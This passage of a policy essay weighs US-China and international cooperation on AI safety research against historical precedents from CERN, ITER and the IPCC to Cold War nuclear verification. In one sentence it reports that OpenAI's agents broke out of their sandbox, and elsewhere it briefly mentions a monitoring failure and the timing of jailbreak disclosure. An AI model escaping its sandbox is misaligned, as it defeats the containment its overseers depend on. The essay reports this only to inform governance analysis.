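Some opponents would reject even projects that look harmless, because people learn from each other when they work together, whatever the project is about. A visiting researcher may find out how a laboratory organises its experiments or which ideas it has abandoned, and no list of approved topics can prevent this. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, and experts did not expect the two governments' talks to cover technological cooperation.

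The worry has some historical basis. Bucknall and colleagues note that American joint ventures in China significantly boosted the country's technology industry. Microsoft opened a research laboratory there in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. But knowledge also flowed out of China. In 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning and that researchers everywhere could use.

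Refusing to cooperate on safety now would withhold less than it might have in 1998. China already has large groups of safety researchers, and its scientists have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017. Chinese companies also have other ways to learn from American models. According to 世界新聞網's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*, Washington accuses them of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A safety project adds to a rival's skills only what the rival could not have learned elsewhere. That is probably very little for published protocols and much more for unpublished ways of drawing out a model's abilities.

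Some skills are also worth sharing with a rival. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make biological weapons. People anywhere can misuse an open-weight model, so Americans would benefit if Chinese developers became better at preventing misuse. The benefit is smaller where users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model.

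The country that leads in AI can also learn from cooperation. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing would presumably gain similar insight into American AI, so this helps the United States only if it learns something more valuable than it reveals. The exchange may well be uneven. 联合早报 reports that Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said American companies may have noticed risks that Chinese developers will not see until they catch up. A warning about such a risk could prevent an accident in China but could also reveal what the newest American models can do.

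The objection is strongest where cooperation requires access to advanced hardware or unpublished methods, as some verification work does. Engineers who jointly design a tamper-resistant device for AI chips may have to study how those chips work, but the United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. China would also have reason to distrust an American device inside its data centres. Rivals can avoid some of these problems by starting with published methods and checks that work outside the chip, and by leaving chip design to each country.

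## Lessons from international scientific projects and assessments

Countries that know which research they can safely share must still decide how to share it, and other sciences offer some models. CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, pooled equipment, while the Human Genome Project pooled data. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, pooled judgement. Each gave countries a particular reason to take part, but AI safety research offers only some of those reasons.

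### CERN

After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States. Hoos and Irgens recount in *The European Commission is playing with words* that 12 European countries pooled their resources to create CERN because none could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone. According to the conference record on Overheid.nl (1953), the 12 states that approved the founding treaty included communist Yugoslavia but neither superpower.

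CERN's founders moved fairly fast by diplomatic standards. A French official read out the first public proposal in December 1949, and the treaty came into force four years and nine months later, in September 1954. If somebody had proposed an international AI laboratory in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, and the process had taken as long, its treaty would have come into force in November 2026.

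CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) contains several terms that an AI laboratory could copy:

- CERN does no military work and makes its results generally available. But members do not have to hand over information if they think that would harm their security.
- Members pay in proportion to national income, and only for the programmes they join.
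- A country that joins late also pays towards equipment the others have already built, and its payment reduces their contributions.
- Each country has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two-thirds of the countries voting.

The charge for joining late prevents one kind of free riding, because a country cannot save money by waiting for the others to build the machine. However, a country that never joins can still read the published results.

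The voting rule would be harder to transfer. CERN is collecting 1.23 billion Swiss francs from its 25 members in 2026, with Germany paying 20.4 per cent and Estonia 0.17 per cent. If all the members vote, the 17 smallest contributors can pass a budget even though they pay less than 23 per cent of it. The United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models, would be unlikely to accept this rule for AI.

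CERN's members needed each other because the machines were too expensive for any one of them. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked for a decade on its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. AI computing is expensive too, but companies have already bought a lot of it, and a new laboratory could add chips in stages. Some safety experiments are also cheap. Anthropic's experiment with nine automated researchers cost about $18,000. Outside researchers mostly lack access to the newest models, which belong to companies with commercial reasons to keep them private. CERN's founders did not have this problem because nobody owned the accelerator they wanted to use.

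Particle physicists can also wait years for a new experiment, because the particles they study, such as the Higgs boson, do not change. According to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, CERN will decide on its next accelerator in 2028, and the current one will keep taking measurements until the early 2040s. An AI safety laboratory that took as long to plan its experiments would be studying models that nobody used any more.

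### ITER

ITER is in one way a closer parallel, because its members include rivals. The idea gained support in 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan backed joint fusion research. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the present agreement in 2006, and each sits on the governing council. The European Union bears about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the other six about 9 per cent each. The members contribute mostly parts rather than cash, so each member's engineers learn to make components for a fusion reactor.

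ITER's members supply components for the project, which gives every member a reason to stay and makes any one of them hard to replace. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status, but ITER kept Russia as a full member. The arrangement also makes ITER slow, because components from different countries have to fit together and some arrived with defects that needed lengthy repairs. Bucknall and colleagues report that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it.

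Rivals could share fusion research partly because nobody expected to sell fusion power for decades. AI companies can sell a more reliable model within weeks, so a method that improves reliability is worth money immediately. The ITER arrangement would suit research further from the market. For example, countries could divide up the components of a device that verifies how computers are used, as long as each could inspect the others' parts for backdoors. Such a project could tolerate some delay, but not a nine-year delay like ITER's.

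### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, divided the work of reading human DNA among laboratories in several countries, with most of the work in the United States and Britain. In February 1996, leaders of the effort met in Bermuda and agreed on three rules:

1. Laboratories would put assembled stretches of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours.
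2. They would publish finished sequences immediately.
3. They would aim to keep the whole sequence in the public domain, free for anyone to use.

Scientists normally keep data to themselves until they publish, and some also wanted patents. Under the Bermuda rules, no laboratory could gain a lead over the others by withholding its data. The rules worked largely because a few public and charitable funders paid for most of the sequencing and could make rapid release a condition of the money. The rules did not prevent free riding by Celera, a company that set out in 1998 to sequence the genome first and used the public data while restricting access to its own.

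The Bermuda rules are probably the closest real example of the immediate, full publication that removes the incentive to race in Gan's model. But Gan's result is about capability research, and the companies that do most of it use their own money, so no outside funder could impose such a rule on them. The governments and charities that pay for independent safety research could impose one on the researchers they fund.

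A 24-hour rule would suit some safety findings better than others. Warnings about incidents, and discoveries that a common monitoring method has stopped working, are immediately useful to other developers and lose value if delayed. But if researchers published a new jailbreak within a day, attackers could use it before developers had fixed the flaw. Publishing test questions would let companies train their models on them. Incident reports, unlike DNA sequences, also often embarrass the organization that releases them, so companies that have disclosed incidents weeks or months late would need some pressure to accept a one-day deadline.

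### The IPCC

The IPCC does no research of its own. Since 1988 it has assessed what other scientists have published about climate change, in reports that take several years to write:

1. Governments agree on an outline and nominate experts, from whom the IPCC's elected scientific leadership chooses the authors.
2. The authors draft the report from existing research, and other experts review it.
3. Experts and governments review a second draft.
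4. Government representatives and authors go through the summary for policymakers line by line until every government accepts it.

The scientists keep some protection in the last step because any change to the summary has to be consistent with the underlying scientific report, as Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. The procedure is slow, but a government cannot easily dismiss findings that its own officials have approved.

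The IPCC's procedure relies on a large body of research. According to Ho and colleagues, one recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. By one count, three leading machine-learning conferences published only 2,328 safety papers in eight years, though many others appear elsewhere. Governments nominate the IPCC's experts, but the maturity of climate science limits how far politics can affect the result. Ho and colleagues doubt that AI offers the same protection, because scientists disagree about the basic risks and have done relatively little research on advanced systems.

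Speed is at least as big a problem. The last complete IPCC cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. An AI panel on the same schedule would have started three years before OpenAI's first GPT model and finished after GPT-4. The International AI Safety Report avoids this delay by appearing about once a year without requiring governments to approve it line by line, but this leaves them freer to ignore it. Ho and colleagues suggest that a smaller, less formal panel might respond better to rapid change.

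Governments that approve every line of the IPCC's summaries commit only to the facts in them and still set their own climate targets. The IPCC aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive".

### The ozone panels

The ozone treaties went further, because countries agreed in advance on how they would use the science. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they promised to cooperate on research and observation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and laid down a procedure for revising them:

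1. At least every four years, panels of experts assess the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and costs of replacing the chemicals.
2. The member countries meet and may tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. If they cannot all agree, a qualified majority can decide, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it.
3. To add a new chemical, they have to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

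The original plan was for industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990, after the first assessments, the members agreed to stop using them altogether by 2000. Two years later they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996.

This took more than good science. Companies were developing substitutes for CFCs that they could sell, and the technology panel, which included engineers from industry, told governments which uses could switch and how soon. A company that gave up CFCs could go on making refrigerators. Nobody has an equivalent substitute for a frontier model, but a safer design that performed as well would be one. This is a reason to fund research on such designs, even though companies would want to keep this kind of safety work to themselves.

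Regulators can also measure CFCs in tonnes, but they have no comparable measure of dangerous capability, so proposals for AI limits often use computing power instead. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold over a four-year review period. Governments would therefore have to revise a computing limit far more often than they revised the CFC limits.

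### Versions of a "CERN for AI"

Most proposals to pool AI research are described as a "CERN for AI". *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase to the American scientist Gary Marcus. People have since applied it to very different projects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a facility that provides computing for any large AI project, one for public goods such as medical research, and one devoted to safety.

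Ho and colleagues describe the safety version in the most detail. Their AI Safety Project would recruit leading researchers and give them engineers, large amounts of computing power and access to companies' models. It would publish its safety findings. Its members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join. Ho and colleagues expect governments such as those of the United States and Britain to start the project with AI companies and civil society groups, and membership to broaden later.

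They also identify two serious difficulties, one of which is that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can see new models being built. McAleese counted only about 600 technical staff in dedicated safety organisations in 2025, so a laboratory that hired 300 of them would take half. Ho and colleagues suggest letting company researchers hold posts in both places. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that companies might do less of their own safety research if an international project did it for them.

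The other difficulty is access, because an outsider who can study a model closely may also be able to copy it. Ho and colleagues point out that many evaluations need only the ability to send a model questions and read its answers. Interpretability research needs the model's parameters, but an older model is often enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have since let METR investigate from inside, so access seems negotiable, but both restricted what it could examine or publish. A laboratory that depended on such permission for all its work would have much less freedom than CERN.

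Other versions avoid the problem by building frontier models themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory to develop trustworthy AI, at a cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Its yearly cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. Even that may be too little, since OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a single future training run could cost 100 billion dollars, according to Chatham House. The centre's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes tiers of membership.

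Miles Brundage, one of Ho's co-authors, favours a more ambitious approach that would merge the frontier work of several countries and companies into one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he concedes that the idea has a low "policy readiness level", because nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments. The most restrictive version is MAGIC, a single international project with a moratorium on large-scale AI development everywhere else. As *We can prevent AI disaster* describes it, MAGIC would share its breakthroughs with the outside world only after proving them safe.

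| Proposal | Builds frontier models? | What other developers would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | No | Continue, and give researchers access to their models | Companies may refuse |
| European laboratory | Yes | Continue as before | Cost of catching up |
| Brundage's joint project | Yes | Merge their frontier work into it | Conflicting interests |
| MAGIC | Yes | Stop training above a computing limit | Every major AI power must agree |

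The projects that share this name differ in ways that matter for the argument about shared safety research. The European laboratory would add another competitor, which usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, unless the newcomer is unusually careful and its methods spread. A joint project that absorbed its members' frontier work would reduce the number of competitors, but governments and companies would have to give up far more than research results.

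European politicians have mostly taken up the version that builds AI. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said at a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission later compared a series of large computing centres and a set of research grants to CERN. Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, object that these lack everything that made CERN work. They propose a single European research centre, but its main purpose would be technological independence rather than safety.

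Some support for joint work has come from AI companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably favour a pause if every other developer agreed to one, a condition that no company can meet by itself. He also said he had always hoped that developers would work together scientifically as they approached human-level AI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

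*A CERN for AI is a distraction* makes the sharpest criticism, arguing that a new laboratory would solve the wrong problem because AI safety suffers mainly from weak enforcement and a lack of political will. It argues that the politically realistic laboratory would do little for safety, and that the version that would help, a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies, is unrealistic. It therefore recommends that governments first agree on limits that AI must not cross, then set up an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

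The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument, because OpenAI had monitors that it did not switch on. But enforcement cannot produce a method that nobody has invented, and overseers in the experiments often failed even when they did everything right. The essay also cites the ozone treaties as a case where political agreement came before technical work. The Vienna Convention was a political agreement, but it set no limits on chemicals, and much of it concerned joint research. The ozone case therefore supports starting with shared research at least as well as starting with prohibitions.

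Earlier in 2026, Chatham House argued that binding cooperation was nearly impossible for now because the United States had no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty and China could not accept outside access to its models' parameters. Discussions between the two countries have since progressed, so its description of a standstill looks dated. Its point about access is still a strong argument against any joint laboratory that would need the newest Chinese and American models, but a much weaker one against a Bermuda-style rule for publishing methods, which would not require anyone to give a rival access to a model.

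### What a few successes can prove

Hoos and Irgens attribute CERN's success to six features: a treaty, independence from companies and individual governments, a council that mixes scientists with officials, stable long-term funding, a single site, and visiting researchers who take what they learn home. The list is plausible, but these features may help a project survive without making it fast. ITER also has a treaty, public money, a long time horizon and a single site, and it is nine years late.

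People tend to study projects that survived. Suppose countries propose 50 joint laboratories, 40 of them with a treaty, and one in ten succeeds with or without a treaty. Someone who examines only the five successes will find that four had a treaty and may conclude that treaties help projects succeed. To learn whether they do, that person would also have to examine the 45 failures, which leave fewer records and attract fewer historians.

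CERN may also have been unusually lucky. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, calls it an outlier in diplomatic success and emphasises the role of American interests in its founding. He says the physicist Isidor Rabi won US support for the laboratory partly because it could bind West Germany to its neighbours and slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. Seifert himself labels this account as close to propaganda, so the motives are uncertain. If he is even partly right, CERN had a powerful sponsor whose interests happened to fit the project, which a treaty cannot reproduce. Wright, in *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping*, warns that the comparison can make people wrongly believe they already know how to build such an institution for AI.

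ITER shows that the United States, Russia and China can build advanced technology together, but a single example is weak evidence of how likely they are to do it again.

Comparisons within one project are more informative than comparisons between projects, because more of the background stays the same. Researchers can look at how quickly genome laboratories released data before and after February 1996, or at how CFC limits changed after each assessment. But sequencing machines also improved and substitutes for CFCs became cheaper during those periods, so the Bermuda rules and the ozone panels don't fully explain the changes.

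## Lessons from security cooperation between rival states

Unlike most of CERN's founders, the United States and the Soviet Union were hostile to each other. They spent four decades preparing for nuclear war, yet they cooperated several times to make a nuclear disaster less likely. The successful projects were narrow, and each side kept its weapon designs secret. A much more ambitious 1946 attempt to put all atomic energy under international control failed.

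### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration gave the Soviet Union the basic design. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

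Locks on Soviet nuclear weapons made Americans safer regardless of what else the Soviet Union did, so the United States had a reason to share the design even if it got nothing in return. But sharing the design gave it no way to check whether Soviet forces used the locks. Better locks might also have encouraged commanders to spread their weapons more widely, a form of risk compensation.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks on nuclear weapons as a precedent for making a competitor safer for one's own benefit. It warns that help with AI safety could also advance Chinese capabilities, and suggests that the United States may do better to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. The precedent does not require this much caution. The locks were themselves a technology, and they were safe to share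 because they did not make a bomb more powerful.

### Pugwash and other unofficial contacts

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear dangers. They attended as individuals and could not commit their governments, although the Soviet scientists almost certainly needed official permission to travel. They exchanged ideas rather than technology, and their governments could consider proposals without having to be the ones to make them.

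One of these ideas concerned a ban on nuclear tests. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so in 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders in each country. That December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy a version of this. The scientists had got their idea to both leaders, but they could not settle the political dispute over how many on-site inspections to allow, and the 1963 treaty between the two governments banned tests everywhere except underground.

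American and Chinese weapons scientists also met through unofficial channels. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts how the Los Alamos weapons laboratory received Chinese delegations in 1978 and 1979, showing them basic physics and solar energy projects but keeping them away from classified work. In January 1979 the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, had dinner in Washington with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang, unaware that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

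The dinner led to an invitation to China from Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist whose connection with the weapons programme was little known even there. Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, went once and agreed to return only if he could see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. He walked through its tunnels and took home pieces of rock, which American scientists wanted because the type of ground affects how strongly distant instruments register an explosion.

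Identity checks can evidently miss the most important fact about a partner. But the United States also learned something it could not easily have learned from outside. Hecker, who later directed Los Alamos, argues that such cooperation helped make China a responsible nuclear state, and he rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. He is not a neutral judge, because he took part in many of these contacts. He also acknowledges that China is becoming a near-equal nuclear power, so cooperation did not preserve America's lead.

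### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they had still not ratified the treaty 14 years later. American presidents from Ford to Reagan maintained that distant instruments could not establish whether a Soviet test exceeded the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a reading of 150 kilotons could come from an explosion of anywhere between 75 and 300 kilotons. Reducing the possible error to a factor of 1.3 narrows the range to about 115 to 195 kilotons.

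The United States wanted to measure nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX, in which the explosion's shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. This required access to the other side's test site. Soviet negotiators preferred seismic measurements. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods in a Joint Verification Experiment, and their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement the following May.

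1. Delegations visited each other's test sites in January 1988 to plan the work.
2. Each side brought its own instruments. The Soviet Union let the Americans drill a hole at its Semipalatinsk site with their own rig, and American military aircraft flew across Soviet territory, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported.
3. Both teams measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.
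4. Negotiators in Geneva used the results to agree on verification rules, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

The two sides exchanged measurements and gave each other access to formerly secret sites. They did not have to reveal how their bombs worked, because the instruments measured the shock outside the sealed container.

The experiment was also a negotiating tactic. On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped to persuade the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). In another statement on the day of the second explosion, it declared the method a success (Reagan Library, 1988). Soviet scientists could check that claim against their own readings.

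Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations made the experiment possible, so the experiment alone did not end the deadlock. But it suggests that rivals need not trust each other before they work together. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the experiment gave scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories their first opportunity to work together. The trust that participants later described came mostly from the project. In a comparable experiment in AI verification, each country might use its own equipment to measure a declared training run in the other's data centre.

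### Securing nuclear material after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia's weakness threatened other countries more than its strength did. Hecker explains in *Nuclear cooperation essential* that Russia had inherited tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, over a million kilograms of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that makes a bomb explode) and a nuclear establishment of about a million employees. Thieves might steal some of the material, or another government might hire the scientists.

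Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, needed permission even to have his scientists talk to their Russian counterparts. The US energy secretary gave it in early December 1991, according to Bunn's (2016) review of *Doomed to Cooperate*, a book Hecker edited. By February 1992, the directors of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories were visiting each other with both governments' approval.

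American and Russian nuclear laboratories began with basic science, such as the physics of extreme magnetic fields, and moved on to the security of nuclear material once they trusted each other. The official effort to protect this material had been very slow. In 1994 the laboratories quickly fitted a few Russian buildings with modern security and accounting systems, then planned to do the same across Russia's whole nuclear complex. Russian security managers had to accept Americans inside buildings whose defences had existed mainly to keep American spies out. The joint work eventually extended to naval fuel and the storage of warheads, and produced more than 400 articles and conference papers.

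Hecker's *Epilogue* (2023) reports that Russia had no serious nuclear accident, lost very little material and had no weapons stolen. It adds that neither side compromised its national security information, though successful spying might have gone undetected. Nobody can know what would have happened without the programme, and Hecker gives much of the credit to Russian staff who kept working through hard times. *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the United States also agreed in 1993 to buy 500 tonnes of Russian weapons-grade uranium for conversion into reactor fuel. The breakthrough of 1994 is better evidence that the laboratories' relationships were valuable, because the official programme had been attempting the same task with little success.

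After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, the United States and Russia stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists. The scientists' joint work had already declined, partly because Russia mainly wanted science and nuclear energy projects while the United States mainly wanted security projects, and each treated what the other wanted as a favour. Cooperation on AI could stall similarly if one country wanted research and the other wanted incident reports.

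This case also resembles today's AI rivalry the least. Russia in the 1990s was poor and needed help, unlike the United States or China today, and the United States was not racing it to develop a new technology.

### Simple and complex safety technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why rivals share some safety technologies more easily than others. A country can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Ding bases this argument on American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, including failed attempts. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing complex technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust,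 because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

The cases mostly fit this explanation. Sharing the early locks took little more than a description, while securing Russian nuclear material took years of work inside sensitive buildings. The Joint Verification Experiment suggests a way to avoid some of this difficulty. Its instruments were complex, but each team operated its own, so neither had to teach the other how to build them.

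Ding's distinction puts alignment methods, and the research that supports them, on both sides of the line.

| Method | What a rival would need | What sharing might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding a model for stopping when a task is impossible | A description | Very little |
| Filtering dangerous text out of training data | A description and a working filter | Which knowledge is most dangerous |
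| Training a frontier model on human feedback | Unpublished data and practical experience | How to make models more useful |
| Joint interpretability research on the newest model | Access to its parameters | The model itself |

Methods that look simple in a paper can also be difficult to use. For example, the best weak-to-strong method that Anthropic's automated researchers found did not carry over to the company's production training. A rival that received only the written method might have the same problem, and solving it could require discussing exactly how each side trains its models.

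This difficulty may be smaller for software because developers can share working code, which contains more practical detail than a diagram of a lock. AI agents can also supply some of the missing engineering skill. Both make safety methods easier to transfer, but they would do the same for capability research.

Unlike a bomb, an AI system can try to get past its safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their sandbox. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) similarly expect nuclear accidents to be easier to prevent than AI accidents because bombs and power plants are not adaptive, intelligent systems. An AI safeguard may therefore need repeated improvement, which would make a single transfer less useful than it was with the early bomb locks.

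### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its officials were seriously considering giving them up. A group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous stage of atomic production. Countries could still do peaceful research and run power plants. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the system broke down.

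Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan tougher. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain punishment for violators and said that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once an adequate system of control was in operation.

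According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the plan also required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. The Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States gave up very little and could still withdraw. The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first, calling for countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. It left penalties to national laws and kept the veto.

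Dividing a bargain into small steps can make it less risky to go first. If each side has to give up something worth 100, a side that gives it up all at once may lose 100 if the other cheats. If they alternate in steps of 10, it risks only about 10 at a time. This works only if the steps are roughly equal and neither side can gain a decisive advantage from a single step. The early steps of the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up much more than the United States, while the Soviet proposal would have required the United States to surrender its whole advantage almost immediately.

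In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Both superpowers kept working on bombs throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that any one of several causes was enough to make it fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 American officials had given up hope, and both they and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister may not have thought an agreement was possible or even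 desirable.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, is far weaker than the authority Baruch proposed. It helps countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects their facilities to check that they are not diverting material to weapons, but it does not own uranium mines or run the world's reactors. The idea came from President Eisenhower, who proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under strict regulation because he feared it would otherwise spread unregulated. The Soviet Union soon joined the effort, but Mao Zedong dismissed the offer as propaganda, and China did not join the agency until 1984, as Hecker notes.

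Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. For a given period they calculate:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships 40, it should have 110 left. If inspectors find only 102, 8 kilograms are missing, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. Measurement errors can hide small thefts at a large plant, and inspectors cannot do this accounting at a plant that a country has never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities.

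In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. The comparison has several weaknesses.

Plutonium is scarce, and stealing it leaves less behind, but an AI model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted models before and after the theft would find nothing missing. Chips are easier to count, but inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether someone has already copied a finished model.

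Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, but private companies lead in AI and would also have to comply with any agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI already has wide economic uses, so strict controls on it would disrupt much more ordinary business than controls on nuclear technology.

The rewards of getting ahead may also differ between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add relatively little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If no such point exists, leaders will find it harder to accept limits on AI than on warheads.

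The IAEA also inspects the leading nuclear powers much less thoroughly than countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this would be least thorough with the countries most likely to build dangerous systems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes a related complaint, that a club of technologically advanced states could entrench inequality between themselves and everyone else. To reduce the danger from frontier models, an AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China first, which is close to what Baruch failed to achieve.

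Baruch wanted his proposed international authority to do its own advanced research, because inspectors who understood less than the people they inspected would miss violations. This part of his design may be worth keeping, since AI inspectors would have the same problem. A shared programme of research on evaluations could help train them.

### What the successes had in common

The weapon locks, the joint explosions and the laboratory work shared four conditions, most of which the Baruch Plan lacked.

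| Condition | Weapon locks | Joint explosions | Laboratory work | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gained if the other behaved more safely or openly | Yes | Yes | Yes | In principle |
| The work did not require weapon secrets | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| The leaders involved wanted a result | Yes | Yes | Yes, at first | Doubtful |
| Each side kept its nuclear deterrent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

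The four cases in the table cannot establish which condition matters most, because the Baruch Plan lacked several at once. The three successes also came long after the Soviet Union had its own bomb, and roughly equal rivals may find it easier to cooperate than a country with a monopoly and one trying to break it.

Fear of a common disaster and support from experts were not enough to secure international control of the atomic bomb. The 1946 talks failed even though fear of atomic war was intense and many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control.

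Several proposals for sharing AI safety research meet the conditions fairly well. Sharing a warning that a monitoring method has failed, or a way to train models to abandon impossible tasks, benefits both sides and requires neither to give up its best models. A single international project that replaced all national frontier development would face most of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan. Joint testing of the newest models falls in between, because each country keeps its models but may reveal how they work.

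The form of cooperation also affects how long its benefits last. NTI (2026), an American organisation working to reduce nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has derailed official talks between the United States and China on nuclear security, ten years after they opened a joint training centre near Beijing. Experts from both countries met there unofficially in July 2026 to continue the discussion. Governments can cancel inspections and joint experiments whenever relations worsen, as the United States and Russia did with laboratory visits in 2014, but a country that has already learned a safety method from the other can keep using it.

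## What international cooperation on AI safety has produced so far

The record of international cooperation on AI safety goes back only about three years, to the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union built up their record of security cooperation over decades. Since the summit, friendly governments have tested AI models together and funded research in one another's countries. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, but they have not announced any joint research.

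### Joint tests by the safety institutes

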